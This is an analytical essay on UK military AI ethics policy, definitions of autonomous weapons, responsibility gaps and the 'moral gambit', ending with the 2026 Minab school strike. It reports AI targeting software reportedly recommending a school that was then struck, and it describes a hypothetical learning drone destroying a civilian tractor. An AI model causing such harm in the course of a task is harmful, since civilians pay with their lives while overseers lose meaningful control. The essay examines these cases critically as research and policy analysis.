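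Taddeo also joined the ministry's AI Ethics Advisory Panel, which had no decision-making powers. The *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2021) for March already noted that conflicts of interest might arise. The minutes for 7 October list Taddeo as attending, so she was involved before 2022, the start date given in the biography that accompanies her London lecture. According to the ministry, the panel played a crucial role in developing the principles, but officials also consulted more than 100 experts over 18 months. The panel took no part in policy on lethal autonomous weapons.

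Taddeo spoke at a meeting of the all-party parliamentary group on AI, an informal group of MPs and peers, in September 2022 (Big Innovation Centre, *Artificial Intelligence, National Security & Defence*, 2022). Her evidence to a Lords committee in April 2023, transcribed in the House of Lords' *Artificial intelligence in weapons systems* (2023), is the fullest account of her work on the panel. Members commented on drafts, and Taddeo's comments included suggestions about wording, so she had some part in drafting the ministry's principles. She said that the ministry took the feedback very seriously, but that a 90-minute meeting "did not even scratch the surface" of many issues. Her evidence does not show which words changed because of her suggestions, or whether the ministry drew on the 2021 paper.

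Lord Browne, a former Defence Secretary, asked whether the ministry funded any of the academics on the panel. Taddeo acknowledged a "clear, but not secret, conflict of interest" because Dstl paid for part of her research. She agreed that the panel should be more transparent and called for a separate body that could review or veto operations, which she described as "a panel with a stick".

Dstl continued to fund Taddeo's research, including a two-phase project she led from June 2025 to February 2026. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *The Ethics of AI in Defence*, the first phase examined external obstacles to ethical governance, such as geopolitical rivalry and fragmented regulation. The second examined obstacles inside defence organisations and proposed policies to overcome them.

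### UK policy since 2022

The ministry was slow to turn its principles into instructions. The campaign group Drone Wars UK obtained panel papers through a freedom of information request, and its *Military AI* (2023) reported that the ethical guidelines were still in draft. In December 2023 the Lords committee found that the aspiration to be "ambitious, safe, responsible" had "not lived up to reality", according to the group's *Proceed with caution* (2023).

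The ministry then made some progress. The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) explains that it issued more detailed directives, JSP 936, in 2024. By the February meeting recorded in the Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes* (2025), the ministry was also routinely publishing the panel's minutes.

By December 2025 officials wanted to revise the policy. Taddeo attended that month's panel meeting, according to the Ministry of Defence's minutes, which do not attribute comments to individual members. The panel wanted the new version to cover AI agents and to establish ways for people to disagree with a machine. Members also asked for a focus on the ethical risks of *not* using AI. They had last met in February and wanted to meet more often.

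In 2026 the government committed much more money to military AI and pushed to adopt it faster. Its Defence Investment Plan allocates over $6.6 billion to autonomous systems by 2030, according to *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026). In August the UK also gained access to Ukrainian battlefield data for training its systems. *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* (Drone Wars UK, 2026) reports that a new taskforce has £100 million to speed up adoption and exemptions from standard financial and procedural controls. Drone Wars UK is the only source for the claim that the ministry has replaced the ethics panel with an "AI Expert Advisory Group".

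The most ambitious project is the Digital Targeting Web. RUSI's *The UK's Digital Targeting Web* describes it as a network meant to help the forces identify, choose and attack targets faster. The retired general Richard Barrons told MPs that it would help to rank targets and assign them to weapons, which might be missiles or cyber attacks. The 2021 principles would cover only the cyber attacks, while the ministry's principles cover both but are loose about human control. Drone Wars UK quotes a *Financial Times* headline from the summer of 2026 about the UK military considering lethal strikes without human approval. The 2022 policy might permit such strikes, since it accepts operating limits set in advance as a form of human involvement.

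The government's public position has changed little. In October 2026 a minister said the UK continued to promote "safe, legal and ethical" military AI (UK Parliament, *Armed Conflict*, 2026). Cole and Wilkinson want mandatory testing and more transparency. Overton (2026), in *Britain's military AI revolution*, criticises the ministry's secrecy, weak safeguards and reliance on private contractors. The ministry also fails to record civilian harm, as Overton (2026) complains in *Autonomous military targeting*. Without such records it will be very hard to tell whether the principle of harm mitigation is working.

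### Do principles change what people do?

Luke Munn argued in 2022 that AI ethics principles are "meaningless", "isolated" and "toothless". In his view, they are too vague to apply and have little to do with how people build AI, and nothing happens to anyone who ignores them.

In a 2018 experiment that supports this view, Andrew McNamara and two colleagues gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short scenarios involving ethical decisions. They told some participants to consider a professional code of ethics and compared their answers with those of a control group. The code made no statistically significant difference, as Blanchard, Thomas and Taddeo (2024) note in *Ethical governance of artificial intelligence for defence*. The experiment measured survey answers rather than conduct at work, and with 168 participants it could have missed a small effect. The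 result is a good reason not to expect much from publishing principles, but it is weak evidence about directives such as JSP 936, because reading a code is a much weaker intervention than receiving an order.

The government's data ethics centre, which helped write the ministry's principles, also warned that principles and policies would not be enough unless the whole organisation put them into practice (CDEI's *Enabling the responsible use of AI in defence*, 2022).

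Blanchard and colleagues think that defence organisations have skipped a step between principles and guidance. One American worksheet, for example, asks whether a team has identified its stakeholders, but gives no criteria for who counts as one. Staff then have to make ethical judgements for which they may lack the expertise. The paper identifies five areas in which an organisation must make choices before it writes its guidance. They can all be applied to the cyber unit's tool:

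- **Lifecycle.** If the guidance divides the tool's life into only a few stages, the unit may miss risks that arise between them. With too many stages, the repeated checks become unwieldy.
- **Stakeholders.** The unit can consult outsiders and then decide for itself, or let them share in the decision. Sharing may give the decision more legitimacy, but secrecy makes it difficult.
- **Accountability.** Audits before the operation help to ensure compliance with the principles. Disclosure afterwards does more for transparency and public trust.
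- **Auditing.** Relying only on numbers encourages superficial compliance. A tool that classifies 99 servers out of 100 correctly may pass, even if the last one holds the land registry.
- **Transparency and traceability.** The unit must decide what to record and who may see it. Fuller records help investigators but expose more if they leak.

This is a fair answer to the charge that principles are meaningless, because it shows which decisions would make them usable, but it does not show that anyone would enforce them. Blanchard and colleagues leave the choices to the defence organisation, and mention ethics panels with a veto only as one of several tools that others have proposed. They also do not test whether better guidance changes anyone's behaviour. Researchers could test this by repeating the 2018 experiment with military procurement staff, giving half of them detailed guidance and the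 other half only the principles. Taddeo's "panel with a stick" is a better reply to Munn, but the ministry's panel could only advise.

Military law is already enforceable, and Lord Houghton, a former soldier on the Lords committee, doubted that AI needed a new framework. He suggested that an outside board could approve weapons that had proved almost perfectly reliable in repeated tests, so that commanders would not have to judge the technology themselves. Taddeo agreed with much of this, but replied that nobody yet had the criteria such a board would need. Blanchard added that an update can give an AI system abilities that its original legal review did not cover.

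### Should the ministry use military AI at all?

Most of this work is about how armed forces should use AI, and critics may suspect that a defence ministry has little interest in paying for research into whether they should use it at all. The description of Taddeo's latest Dstl project gives this suspicion some support, because it refers to "friction between defence necessity and ethical principles" as though the necessity were already settled. In December 2025, the members of the ethics panel similarly wanted the ministry to present ethics as an "enabler" of faster progress.

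Better guidance on trade-offs does not address the objections of campaigners who think a weapon should not exist. After the strike on a school in Minab, Drone Wars UK rejected the idea that military AI could be made ethical and called for resistance to the rush to deploy it. Verity Coyle of Amnesty International, who gave evidence to the Lords alongside Taddeo, wanted a treaty banning the use of autonomous weapons to target people and banning any that humans cannot meaningfully control.

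Still, the funding does not show that any particular argument is wrong, and Taddeo has criticised the government. She told the Lords that the ethics panel was not enough, and objected to a White Paper on AI because it seemed to assume that regulation hinders innovation. Drone Wars UK used this testimony against the government in *MoD's AI ethics panel expert tells Lord's Committee* (2023). The 2021 principles also prohibit some uses of AI outright, including those that nobody can stop.

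The 2024 paper does less to answer the campaigners. Only a footnote mentions deciding whether a use is justified, as an example of planning. Under the 2021 principle of justified use, the ministry could find that a use is not justified, but it would be judging its own projects unless somebody independent had the power to stop them.

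## Defining autonomous weapons and deciding who is responsible for them

Before a government can promise to restrict autonomous weapons, it has to decide which weapons are autonomous, and governments disagree about this. In *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Taddeo and Blanchard (2022) compared 12 official definitions, ten from states and one each from NATO and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), and proposed their own. In another paper the same year, they asked who is responsible when an autonomous weapon does something nobody foresaw.

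### How a definition can exempt a weapon

Under the UK's 2018 definition, an autonomous system must be "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". A missile that finds and attacks ships by itself does not qualify, because it cannot understand what its commander wants or why. A state with such a demanding definition can renounce autonomous weapons and still build weapons that choose their own targets. The campaign group Article 36 criticised the UK's statement that it had no plans to develop autonomous weapons on these grounds. France's definition has the same effect, since it describes lethal autonomous weapons as future systems with no link to the chain of command.

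Taddeo and Blanchard thought AI was very unlikely ever to understand intent. That forecast looks less certain now that language models can carry out long tasks from loosely worded instructions. Somebody could argue that a weapon built on one passes the British test, but the argument would be about what "understanding" means, and a weapons inspector cannot measure understanding.

In 2018 China listed five basic characteristics of autonomous weapons. The weapon must be lethal, operate without human control throughout its task, be impossible to stop, kill regardless of conditions and targets, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. A manufacturer could escape this definition by fitting an off switch. Humanitarian law already forbids indiscriminate weapons, so a ban on weapons that meet the definition would add very little. In 2011 the Chinese army had used a much wider description,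 covering any weapon that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy targets automatically.

The US and the ICRC instead define autonomous weapons by what they do. For the US, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further human intervention, even if a supervisor can override it. The ICRC's definition is similar. Both cover some weapons already in service, so states can discuss real machines. Taddeo and Blanchard consider these two definitions the most comprehensive but criticise both for omitting a weapon's ability to adapt.

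### Internal states and transition rules

An example makes their own definition easier to follow. An air-defence computer keeps a record of the objects it is tracking and where it expects each to go. This record is part of its *internal state*, its configuration at a given moment. *Transition rules* determine how this state changes. For instance, a rule might raise an object's priority as it comes closer.

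Taddeo and Blanchard define an autonomous weapon as a system that can at least change its internal states to pursue a goal in a changing environment without another agent's direct intervention. It may also be adaptive, meaning that it can change the rules that govern how its states change. Its users must deploy it to exert physical force against an object or a person, and it must be able to "identify, select or attack" the target without another agent's intervention.

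They leave human control out of the definition. An air-defence system may need no help to shoot down a missile, yet an officer can still supervise the system and stop it. States that define autonomy as the absence of control conflate the technical question of how much a weapon can do alone with the moral question of how much control people ought to keep.

Taddeo and Blanchard call a landmine automatic rather than autonomous because it only reacts to a footstep. An air-defence gun with fixed rules is autonomous under their definition because it can still change its internal states by itself. A drone that goes on learning during its mission can also change its rules, and may come to treat a new kind of vehicle as a target.

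| Definition | Landmine | Gun with fixed rules | Learning drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK (2018) | No | No | Only if it understands intent |
| China (2018) | No | No | Only if it is also lethal, indiscriminate and impossible to stop |
| US (2012) and ICRC (2016) | Debatable | Yes | Yes |
| Taddeo and Blanchard | No | Yes | Yes |

The distinction between the mine and the gun is less sharp than they suggest. Their example of a weapon with fixed rules is a sensor that detects an incoming object and triggers a shot, which is much like how a landmine works. A gun that tracks several aircraft and chooses between them differs more clearly from a mine.

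The paper on responsibility quotes an earlier version of the definition, in which the weapon must be able to identify, select *and* attack its target. Under that version, software that only recommends targets to a human is not an autonomous weapon. The later version replaces "and" with "or", so identifying targets could be enough, provided that the purpose is to exert force. A missile that homes in on a target chosen by a pilot might also count. A treaty that adopted the wider version would cover a large part of modern targeting.

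### Is the definition neutral?

Taddeo and Blanchard call their definition "value-neutral", meaning that it serves no strategic aim and does not settle whether any weapon is acceptable. They were responding to a prediction by the UN's disarmament research institute that political and strategic motives would drive the debate over definitions.

The definition is neutral in that narrow sense, and people who disagree about a ban could both use it. But writing it required choosing which features mattered, and it includes adaptation partly for a good moral reason, which is that adaptation makes weapons unpredictable and responsibility hard to assign. These choices also have political consequences. If control is not part of the definition, a ban on autonomous weapons would cover supervised ship defences that navies already use. Norway avoids this result by excluding highly automatic weapons that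 operate within tight limits of space and time. Israel rejects the idea that weapons "decide" anything.

Official wording has nonetheless moved towards their approach. In 2019 the UN's expert group on these weapons treated autonomy in the "identification, selection or engagement of a target" as an essential characteristic, again using "or". The UK's 2022 policy on military AI likewise refers to weapons that identify, select and attack targets, which is a far more useful test than whether a system understands intent.

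### Why responsibility is hard to assign

Suppose the army at the bridge sends the learning drone to disable the ammunition trucks at night. The drone learned on earlier missions that loaded trucks are slow and hot. It finds a villager's tractor towing a generator, classifies it as a truck and destroys it. The drone has correctly applied what it learned, so nothing has malfunctioned.

Taddeo and Blanchard set out four traditional conditions for holding someone morally responsible. The person must have intended the effect, caused it, understood the likely consequences and their moral significance, and had a choice. They set the last condition aside because it concerns free will rather than AI. They think unpredictable weapons undermine the other three. The officer did not intend the tractor's destruction and could not have foreseen it. The officer's order helped cause the loss, but intending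 an action does not mean intending everything it causes.

That last point is again about intention. The causal link from the order to the tractor is intact, so unpredictability seems to break two conditions rather than three, which is still enough for a responsibility gap.

Better engineering would narrow the gap but not close it. Nobody can test a learning system against every possible disturbance, and even a very reliable machine can surprise users who do not know what it will encounter. Taddeo and Blanchard borrow the example of a drone sent to map a network of tunnels. Its operators may know exactly how it reacts to an obstacle but still be unable to predict its route.

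They reject three ways of filling the gap:

- **Collective responsibility** treats everybody involved as a single agent. This works for a group with a shared intention, such as workers on strike, but the drone's programmers, buyers and operators may never have met. Blaming the organisation would also let individuals off, while blaming whoever holds the senior post risks creating scapegoats.
- **Command responsibility** makes officers answer for subordinates whom they could have controlled. It assumes that the officer knew, or should have known, what the subordinate would do. Senior officers may also know less about a particular drone than the technicians who launch it.
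- **Faultless responsibility**, an idea of Floridi's, makes everybody in the network responsible for the harm, whatever they intended. This gives them all a reason to be more careful, but it does not distribute blame or praise.

The 2021 principles relied on faultless responsibility for harm caused by several blameless actions. Those principles did not cover physical force, so the later paper does not contradict them by setting a stricter standard for weapons, under which a villager whose tractor is destroyed is owed more than a general effort to improve.

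Marcus Schulzke defended a version of command responsibility in 2013, arguing that commanders can restrict where, when and against whom a weapon operates, much as they restrict human soldiers, who are also unpredictable. The argument is strong when the commander could have foreseen the type of mistake. For example, an officer who sends a heat-seeking drone into farmland should foresee that it might mistake a tractor for a target. But a soldier who commits a crime that no commander could have foreseen can still be blamed for it, while a drone cannot.

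### The moral gambit

Taddeo and Blanchard propose that people accept responsibility for an autonomous weapon instead of having it assigned to them. In this "moral gambit", those who design, develop or use the weapon do what they can to limit the risks. They then agree in advance to be responsible for whatever it does, foreseen or not, and hope that nothing goes wrong. Nobody may order another person to take the gambit, and holding a rank does not automatically commit anyone to it. Each person accepts blame individually, as a judgement on their own character.

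To make this choice fair, they give defence organisations eight recommendations:

1. Buy systems whose workings people can interpret directly, because explanations added to an opaque model may be inaccurate.
2. Assess what makes the weapon unpredictable when it identifies, selects and engages targets, and reduce it.
3. Ensure that decision-makers understand both the technology and the place where they will use it.
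4. Pass on information about the weapon's design, development and purchase promptly.
5. Justify each use by weighing its risks and benefits and applying the principle of necessity.
6. Minimise the risk of death, for example with a remote off switch.
7. Identify mistakes and provide redress, without treating compensation as a substitute for individual blame.
8. Audit the weapon and the processes for buying and deploying it.

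The officer at the bridge would therefore need to know how the drone recognises trucks and be free to refuse to launch it. The engineers would also have to take the gambit. This is a problem when hundreds of people contribute to the weapon, since one of them may refuse or leave before anyone uses it.

A deeper difficulty is that accepting responsibility may not make someone responsible. If launching the drone was a reasonable risk given what the officer knew, it still seems unfair to blame the officer for a freak result, even if the officer agreed to take the blame. If the risk was reckless, the officer deserves blame with or without an agreement. Someone who guarantees a friend's loan has to pay if the friend defaults, but is not guilty of the default. Similarly, the gambit may be better at establishing who must answer for the harm and put it right than who is to blame.

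In the classic 2007 statement of the problem, Robert Sparrow argued that armies should not use autonomous weapons because neither the programmer, the commander, nor the machine could fairly be held responsible. Taddeo and Blanchard share his premise that we owe it even to our enemies that someone accepts responsibility for their deaths. They disagree with him about non-lethal weapons, where they think a person can close the responsibility gap by voluntarily accepting responsibility.

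### Why the gambit stops at lethal weapons

With a lethal weapon, the officer would be gambling with other people's lives. Taddeo and Blanchard regard the principle of distinction as decisive in the case of civilians. If nobody can predict whom the weapon will identify as a target, using it against people does not respect civilians' immunity.

Enemy soldiers are a harder case because many just war theorists think these soldiers have given up their right not to be killed. Taddeo and Blanchard grant this for the sake of argument, but reply that soldiers give up the right only on certain terms, including a ban on wanton or careless killing. On these terms, a soldier may expect to die because an enemy meant to kill a combatant, but not because an enemy officer gambled on how a machine would behave and was wrong. Taddeo and Blanchard allow that a state fighting for its survival might conceivably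 have a case for using lethal autonomous weapons, but consider this implausible.

This argument is sound against a weapon whose choice of targets nobody can predict, but weaker against one with a small, known error rate. Artillery crews also fire shells that may drift, and just war theory does not forbid all artillery. One would have to show that uncertainty about the weapon is worse than uncertainty about the shell, perhaps because nobody can say how large the uncertainty about the weapon is.

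The distinction between lethal and non-lethal is also unstable, since it depends on the weapon's purpose rather than its effects. An autonomous drone that attacks only empty vehicles might kill a bystander in one mission out of 100, while another that attacks soldiers might hit a civilian in one out of 1,000. The officer is allowed to take the gambit with the first drone but never with the second, even though the first is ten times as dangerous to civilians. Taddeo and Blanchard require users to reduce the risk of accidental death as far as possible, but they leave the acceptable level of risk to further work.

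Their two papers also draw the line between lethal and non-lethal autonomous weapons differently. In the paper on definitions, an autonomous weapon is lethal if its goal is to use physical force against people. In the paper on the gambit, its goal must be to cause death or permanent injury. An autonomous launcher of rubber bullets is lethal by the first definition but not by the second, so it is unclear whether anyone may take the gambit with it.

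### Would armies hold anyone to it?

In a 2023 reply, the philosopher Bartek Chomanski accepted the limit to non-lethal weapons but doubted that the gambit would work in real armies, where accepting responsibility would mean little if officers faced no consequences.

On 29 August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed Zemari Ahmadi, an aid worker, and nine other civilians, seven of them children. The Pentagon first said that the strike had been necessary to stop an attack, then admitted that it was a tragic mistake. In December it announced that nobody would be punished. Armies that treat ten deaths this way are unlikely to be stricter about lesser harms, such as damage to a tractor. Chomanski thinks the problem is structural. Amnesty International explained in 2014 that in the US military justice system, the commander decides whether a case goes to trial, even if it might call the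 commander's own judgement into question.

Chomanski also argues that if armies did enforce the gambit, officers would face blame for harm the weapon caused but rarely for harm it could have prevented, so they might leave it unused even when it would save lives. Chomanski compares this to the US drug regulator. In the early 1980s its reviewers were ready to approve a new form of insulin after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. A supervisor agreed that the evidence was compelling but refused to sign, fearing how a quick approval would look if anything went wrong.

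The first objection is much better supported. The Kabul case involved human decisions, which are easier to trace than a learning machine's, yet nobody was punished. Chomanski bases the second objection, about excessive caution, mostly on the regulator and on UN peacekeepers, and concedes that armies may tolerate more risk. The 2021 principles also offer a partial remedy by requiring an organisation to justify a decision *not* to use AI. Neither objection shows that the gambit is wrong in principle, and Chomanski does not recommend abandoning it. Taddeo kept the same conclusion in the 2025 book.

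### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk missiles struck a girls' primary school in the town of Minab. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, gives a figure of at least 123 children. The US military was using the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence and helps staff choose targets.

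By late November the Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation. US officials have told reporters that American forces carried out the strike, and blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and overreliance on AI. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired general, was giving his opinion, not reporting a finding.

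A UN fact-finding mission was harsher, finding reasonable grounds to believe that the US had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, as Anzalone (2026) reported in *UN Report*. According to Anzalone, the mission also rejected the possibility that the missiles had hit the school by accident during an attack on a neighbouring military site. The attackers could still have relied on outdated intelligence and aimed at the building deliberately without knowing it was a school.

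The companies have not accepted blame. Palantir said there was no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision and he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*. The US military had not officially acknowledged responsibility when The Yeshiva World published *TARGETING OVERHAUL* in September.

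Minab does not directly test the gambit, because Taddeo and Blanchard would forbid the gambit for any lethal weapon, and because Maven is not an autonomous weapon if the definition requires a system to both identify and attack targets. If the definition requires only one of these, Maven might qualify. The 2021 principles do not cover this case either, so neither framework gives clear guidance on software that recommends a target for a human to approve.

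The public evidence also points to negligence, in the form of stale data and ignored warnings, rather than a responsibility gap. People can be responsible for negligence even if they intended no harm. This favours Schulzke's view that commanders are already responsible, and Chomanski's doubt that armies will act on that responsibility. There would be a gap only if the investigation showed that Maven had recommended the school for reasons nobody could have anticipated.

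Still, human approval may be little more than a formality. American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, about one every 86 seconds. If 20 teams had shared the checks and prepared nothing in advance, each would have had less than half an hour per target. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to check that targets are legitimate. An officer in that position formally decides but may not know enough to meet the third of Taddeo and Blanchard's conditions. The commanders who set the pace could foresee this, and their responsibility is easier to establish.

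The institutions that might have enforced it had weakened. In 2022, the year after the Kabul strike, the Pentagon began a programme to reduce civilian harm through more careful planning and mapping of where civilians were. The Trump administration ended it in 2025, as Allam (2026) reported in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*. After Minab, US Central Command tightened its procedures and began to use more AI to verify intelligence. The AI could catch outdated records that a tired analyst would miss. But Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the greater risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards, whether a human or a machine made the decision.
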